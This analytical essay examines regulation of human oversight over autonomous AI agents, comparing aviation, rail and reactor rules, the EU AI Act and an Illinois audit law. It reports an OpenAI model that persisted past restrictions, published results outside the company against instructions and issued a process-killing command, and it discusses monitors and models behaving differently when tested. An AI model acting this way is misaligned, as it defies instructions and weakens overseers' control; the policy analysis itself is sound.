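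A company's own use of its agents gets less outside attention than its products do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European law. It covers released models and, "in some cases", models used only internally, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight.

### How OpenAI restored access to a long-running agent

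OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes one such internal decision. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published results outside the company although it had been instructed to post them only internally.

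OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. Its approval system was designed to check one action at a time, and the company found that each action could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result no user would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

Staff then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better on long runs, where it had tended to lose track of them. They added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. They also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done.

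OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and those they missed were all rated low in severity. OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access. It had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards by the time it published its account several weeks later.

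OpenAI therefore judged its own monitoring sufficient and names no outside reviewer. It does not report how many situations it replayed, what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught, or what result would have kept the model switched off. If it replayed 30 situations and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be almost 10%, by the formula used earlier for driverless cars. The replays also did not match the original situations exactly, because the model does not always do the same thing twice.

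The severity ratings also deserve some doubt. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it timed out. Rating that command by the harm it caused would understate the risk, just as a railway would learn little about its signalling if it rated a train passing a red signal by whether a collision followed.

OpenAI was still right to begin with limited access, stop when it found a problem, and publish an unflattering account of what happened. This is staged approval, but OpenAI was both applicant and regulator. The monitor was deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt users less. That may be right, since people quickly tire of false alarms, but it also further reduces checking, and again only OpenAI decides whether the change is safe.

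### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

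The article sets a number of people for only one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is the closest the Act comes to a minimum staffing rule. For other uses, the amount of oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which leaves a provider plenty of room for judgement.

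Under the EU AI Act, an agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but one that writes software or books travel usually does not. The Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit, education and policing, and also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

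The amendments also include a form of equivalence test. The European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for a product if the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. The purpose is to avoid duplication and unnecessary paperwork, according to a Council of the EU document. The test compares two sets of legal requirements, so the Commission can apply it without any evidence of how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

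### EASA's proposal for AI in aviation

For aircraft, the AI Act applies through aviation law. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that correspond to the Act's high-risk requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) sorted AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people.

| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does | EASA's work so far |
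|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not deal with it directly | No human role to regulate |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | Makes the decision | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions itself | Oversees it | Proposed rules, November 2025 |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | May be elsewhere or absent | Concept paper, June 2026 |

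An agent that works for days between alerts is closest to Level 3, the final level, which the proposed rules do not cover. EASA (2026) has only begun to explore Level 3 in its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in an aviation training publication, Level 3 is split into 3A, where a person can still override the system, and 3B, where nobody can.

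EASA says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong. It also links the amount of evidence an AI tool needs to how much people check its output. The tool itself may not need approval if somebody independently verifies everything it produces, but it has to meet a standard that matches the risk if people rely on its output without checking. A developer that applied this principle to agents would have to produce more evidence each time it removed a human check.

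EASA told Halldale that, under the proposal, it would not let AI systems keep learning while in service. Developers would have to train them separately and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented process. EASA would also initially limit how critical an AI system's job could be.

EASA's rulemaking is slow compared with AI development. The agency published its plan for AI in May 2023 and its first proposal in November 2025, then took comments for four months, until 10 March 2026. In September it had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to each part of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, interprets EASA's plans to mean that the agency expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A system before 2035 and the first Level 3B systems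 in 2050, he told Halldale. If those dates are right, aviation will probably have little experience of operating autonomous AI to offer other industries for many years.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois chose to check AI companies rather than approve their systems. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

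The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models.

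From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

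The auditor checks whether the developer has met requirements that the developer largely writes. If a developer's framework allows an agent to run unattended for a week, the auditor can confirm that the developer followed the framework, but has no duty to decide whether a week is too long. The law also does not require a developer to get approval before reducing human checks. Starting in 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, but this is a form of registration.

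Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It is debatable whether the incidents OpenAI described would qualify. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An auditor in 2028 might therefore never examine a decision like OpenAI's.

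The bill had been pending since January 2025, but both chambers passed it within 16 days of its Senate sponsor filing the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a Senate vote of 52 to 5 on 21 May and a House vote of 110 to 0 on 27 May. The rule on train crews took almost eleven years, but a second person on each train can cost a railroad far more than an annual audit costs a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

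### Arguments about borrowing from older industries

The safety case is the idea that AI researchers have borrowed most directly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests using safety cases for decisions about internal use too. The appeal is that a developer has to make an argument others can challenge, instead of listing the tests it ran. But in the paper, "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable, which leaves the same gap as California's truck rules.

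In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and want to rethink the foundations of their use in AI. Engineers in an industry that has built hundreds of similar reactors or aircraft know a good deal about how they fail, but a developer writing a safety case for a new kind of agent knows much less about how it might fail, so a well-structured argument may rest on guesses.

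EASA's paper gives reasons against copying aviation's methods unchanged. Engineers usually certify software by breaking down what it should do into precise requirements and checking each one. The behaviour of a system that learns from data is hard to specify this way, and may change with its data, its surroundings or an update. EASA also says it does not intend other authorities to copy its model as it stands.

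The European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It told Halldale that systems whose workings nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Letting only people make decisions would rule out much of EASA's Level 2, in which the system takes some decisions under human oversight. The association also wants pilots to give collective consent before companies use data from their flights, and to share in any profits.

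Companies have helped draft the aviation rules. EASA's working group included Boeing, Thales, the training company CAE and Amazon, along with the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. OpenAI, writing about its own agents, argues for "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system to a few users, watches closely and learns from the failures. It reasons that no fixed set of tests can cover everything. OpenAI's own experience supports this, but the argument also favours letting companies deploy systems before they can prove much about them.

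Eding Yi, an academic writing in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), argues that regulators who certify a machine must also define what it may decide and who is responsible for any harm it causes. This applies even more to AI agents than to air taxis, because an air taxi can only fly somewhere, while an agent with access to a company's accounts can do almost anything an employee can.

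### Comparing the new arrangement with the old

EASA asked whether one pilot at the controls in cruise was as safe as two. A developer could make the same comparison for AI agents by randomly assigning each task either to an agent that needs approval for every action or to one that is only monitored. It would then count the serious unwanted actions in each group that nobody stopped in time.

This method suits agents better than aircraft because a developer can run an identical task many times under both arrangements, which nobody can do with flight crews. Agents can also produce enough data quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in serious harm takes about 30,000 tasks with no serious harm. A company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day could run that many in three days.

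The count will be too low if harm takes time to appear. A derailment is obvious at once, but a fault that an agent leaves in software may go unnoticed for months.

The greater difficulty is the lack of an agreed baseline. No rule sets how carefully users must check an agent's actions before approving them, whereas airline rules set the number of pilots at two. If most users click "yes" without reading, a monitor only has to do better than a check that hardly works. A company could instead compare its agent with an employee doing the same job, but few companies count their employees' mistakes.

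Without a fixed baseline, a developer can also remove checks gradually and compare each arrangement only with the one before it. If each change makes serious harm 20% more likely, and the trial is too small to detect the difference, five changes will multiply the risk by about 2.5:

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

A regulator could prevent this by always comparing the latest arrangement with the original one.

### Trials in a simulated workplace

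NuScale's operators showed in a simulator that three of them could run 12 reactors. A developer can likewise build a copy of a company's computer systems, give the agent work there and measure how often it does something it shouldn't, how often the monitor detects it and whether a person can take over in time. OpenAI's replay was a small trial of this kind. OpenAI also found that improvements on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, which is some evidence that test results carry over to real use.

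Developers can easily simulate thousands of runs, but the large number can make the results seem more precise than they are. Suppose a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each without a failure. The 3,000 runs show that the agent is reliable in those scenarios. But even if the developer chose them at random from all the kinds of situation an agent might meet, the agent could still fail in almost 10% of those kinds, because only 30 have been sampled. In practice, developers test the situations they have thought of rather than a random sample, and OpenAI's original tests missed the persistence that caused the trouble.

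Reactor operators can rehearse a limited list of accidents, although Three Mile Island showed that the list can be incomplete. There is no such list for an AI agent that can use any program on a computer, so simulator trials are more convincing for an agent with a narrow job, such as processing refunds up to a fixed amount.

Another problem is that an AI model may detect a test and act differently from how it would at work. A perfect score may then show only that the model behaves well when it detects a test. Reactor simulators have no close parallel to this problem. Operators know they are being tested and probably try harder than on a dull night shift, but the simulated reactor cannot behave better because someone is watching. Testers of AI models can make their simulations more realistic and compare the results with samples of real work, but as long as they cannot rule out that a model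 is behaving differently under test, a good result deserves less weight than a bad one.

### Requiring a minimum amount of experience

California requires a million test miles before a truck company can apply for a commercial driverless permit. A similar rule for AI agents might require an agent to complete a set number of tasks with human approval, and then more with monitoring alone, before its developer could relax the checks further.

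Tasks differ from one another far more than test miles do. One task may be to summarise a memo and another to move money between bank accounts. A developer could quickly reach any required number of tasks by choosing easy ones, so a regulator would have to set a minimum for each kind of task, much as California requires truck companies to test on the kinds of road they will use.

Frequent updates make the total number of completed tasks harder to interpret. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day needs a month to reach 30,000, so if its developer replaces the underlying model every three weeks, no version will reach that total. Restarting the count after each update would be safest but might delay improvements, including fixes for known faults. Keeping the full count would assume that the new model behaves like the old one. Under EASA's requirement for controlled updates, the regulator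 at least knows when a system has changed. A reasonable compromise would be to carry over part of the total after a small update and none after a new model, but developers have no agreed way to tell how different two models are.

The tasks are also not fully independent, because thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. In San Francisco, for example, a power cut stopped many Waymo cars at the same time. A year of good work may not include the unusual situation in which every copy makes the same mistake.

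Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of using one AI model to check another. Suppose that an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100 and that a second model misses a tenth of those mistakes. Together they let through one mistake in 1,000 tasks. But if the checker is built from the same model, it may be blind to half the agent's mistakes and miss a tenth of the rest:

0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055, or about one in 180 tasks

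A human checker is less likely than a machine checker to share the agent's blind spots, which is a good reason to keep some human checks even when the machine catches more mistakes overall.

### Permission that lapses when errors rise

The track waiver requires railroads to resume the second weekly inspection when defects exceed a limit. A similar permission for agents might let a company skip approvals for a named kind of task as long as the monitor finds fewer than, say, five serious unwanted actions in every 10,000 runs. Otherwise, a person would have to approve each action again.

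This method fits agents well in some ways. A developer can switch approval requests back on in minutes, while a railroad that has laid off its inspectors cannot get them back in a day. The method also works for new models, since each could start with full approval requirements that are loosened if it performs well. OpenAI's pause had the same effect as a reversion condition, but the company had announced no threshold in advance and could have chosen not to pause.

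The people who give the approvals would be harder to bring back. A company that has reorganised around unattended agents may have nobody left with the time or knowledge to judge what the agents are doing. Bainbridge expected the same problem with operators who no longer run the plant by hand. The permission could require a company to keep enough trained staff to resume the approvals. The track waiver has no such requirement for inspectors.

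The error count also depends on the monitor, so a company with a poor monitor would look safer than one with a good monitor. The track waiver has a similar weakness, because its limits cover only the defects that the machines can measure. An independent tester could correct for this by planting harmless violations and recording how many the monitor finds. If it finds 30% of them, then three recorded real violations suggest that about ten occurred. The planted violations would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the next failure will look like.

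A reversion condition takes effect only after harm has happened. This is acceptable for small errors that people can undo, such as a misfiled document or a wrong refund. It cannot prevent a first failure as large as those the Illinois law covers, so a developer would need other evidence before removing the checks on agents that could cause one. No public authority collects the error counts such a scheme would need. The summaries that developers must send to Illinois cover only catastrophic risks, and the developers write them themselves.
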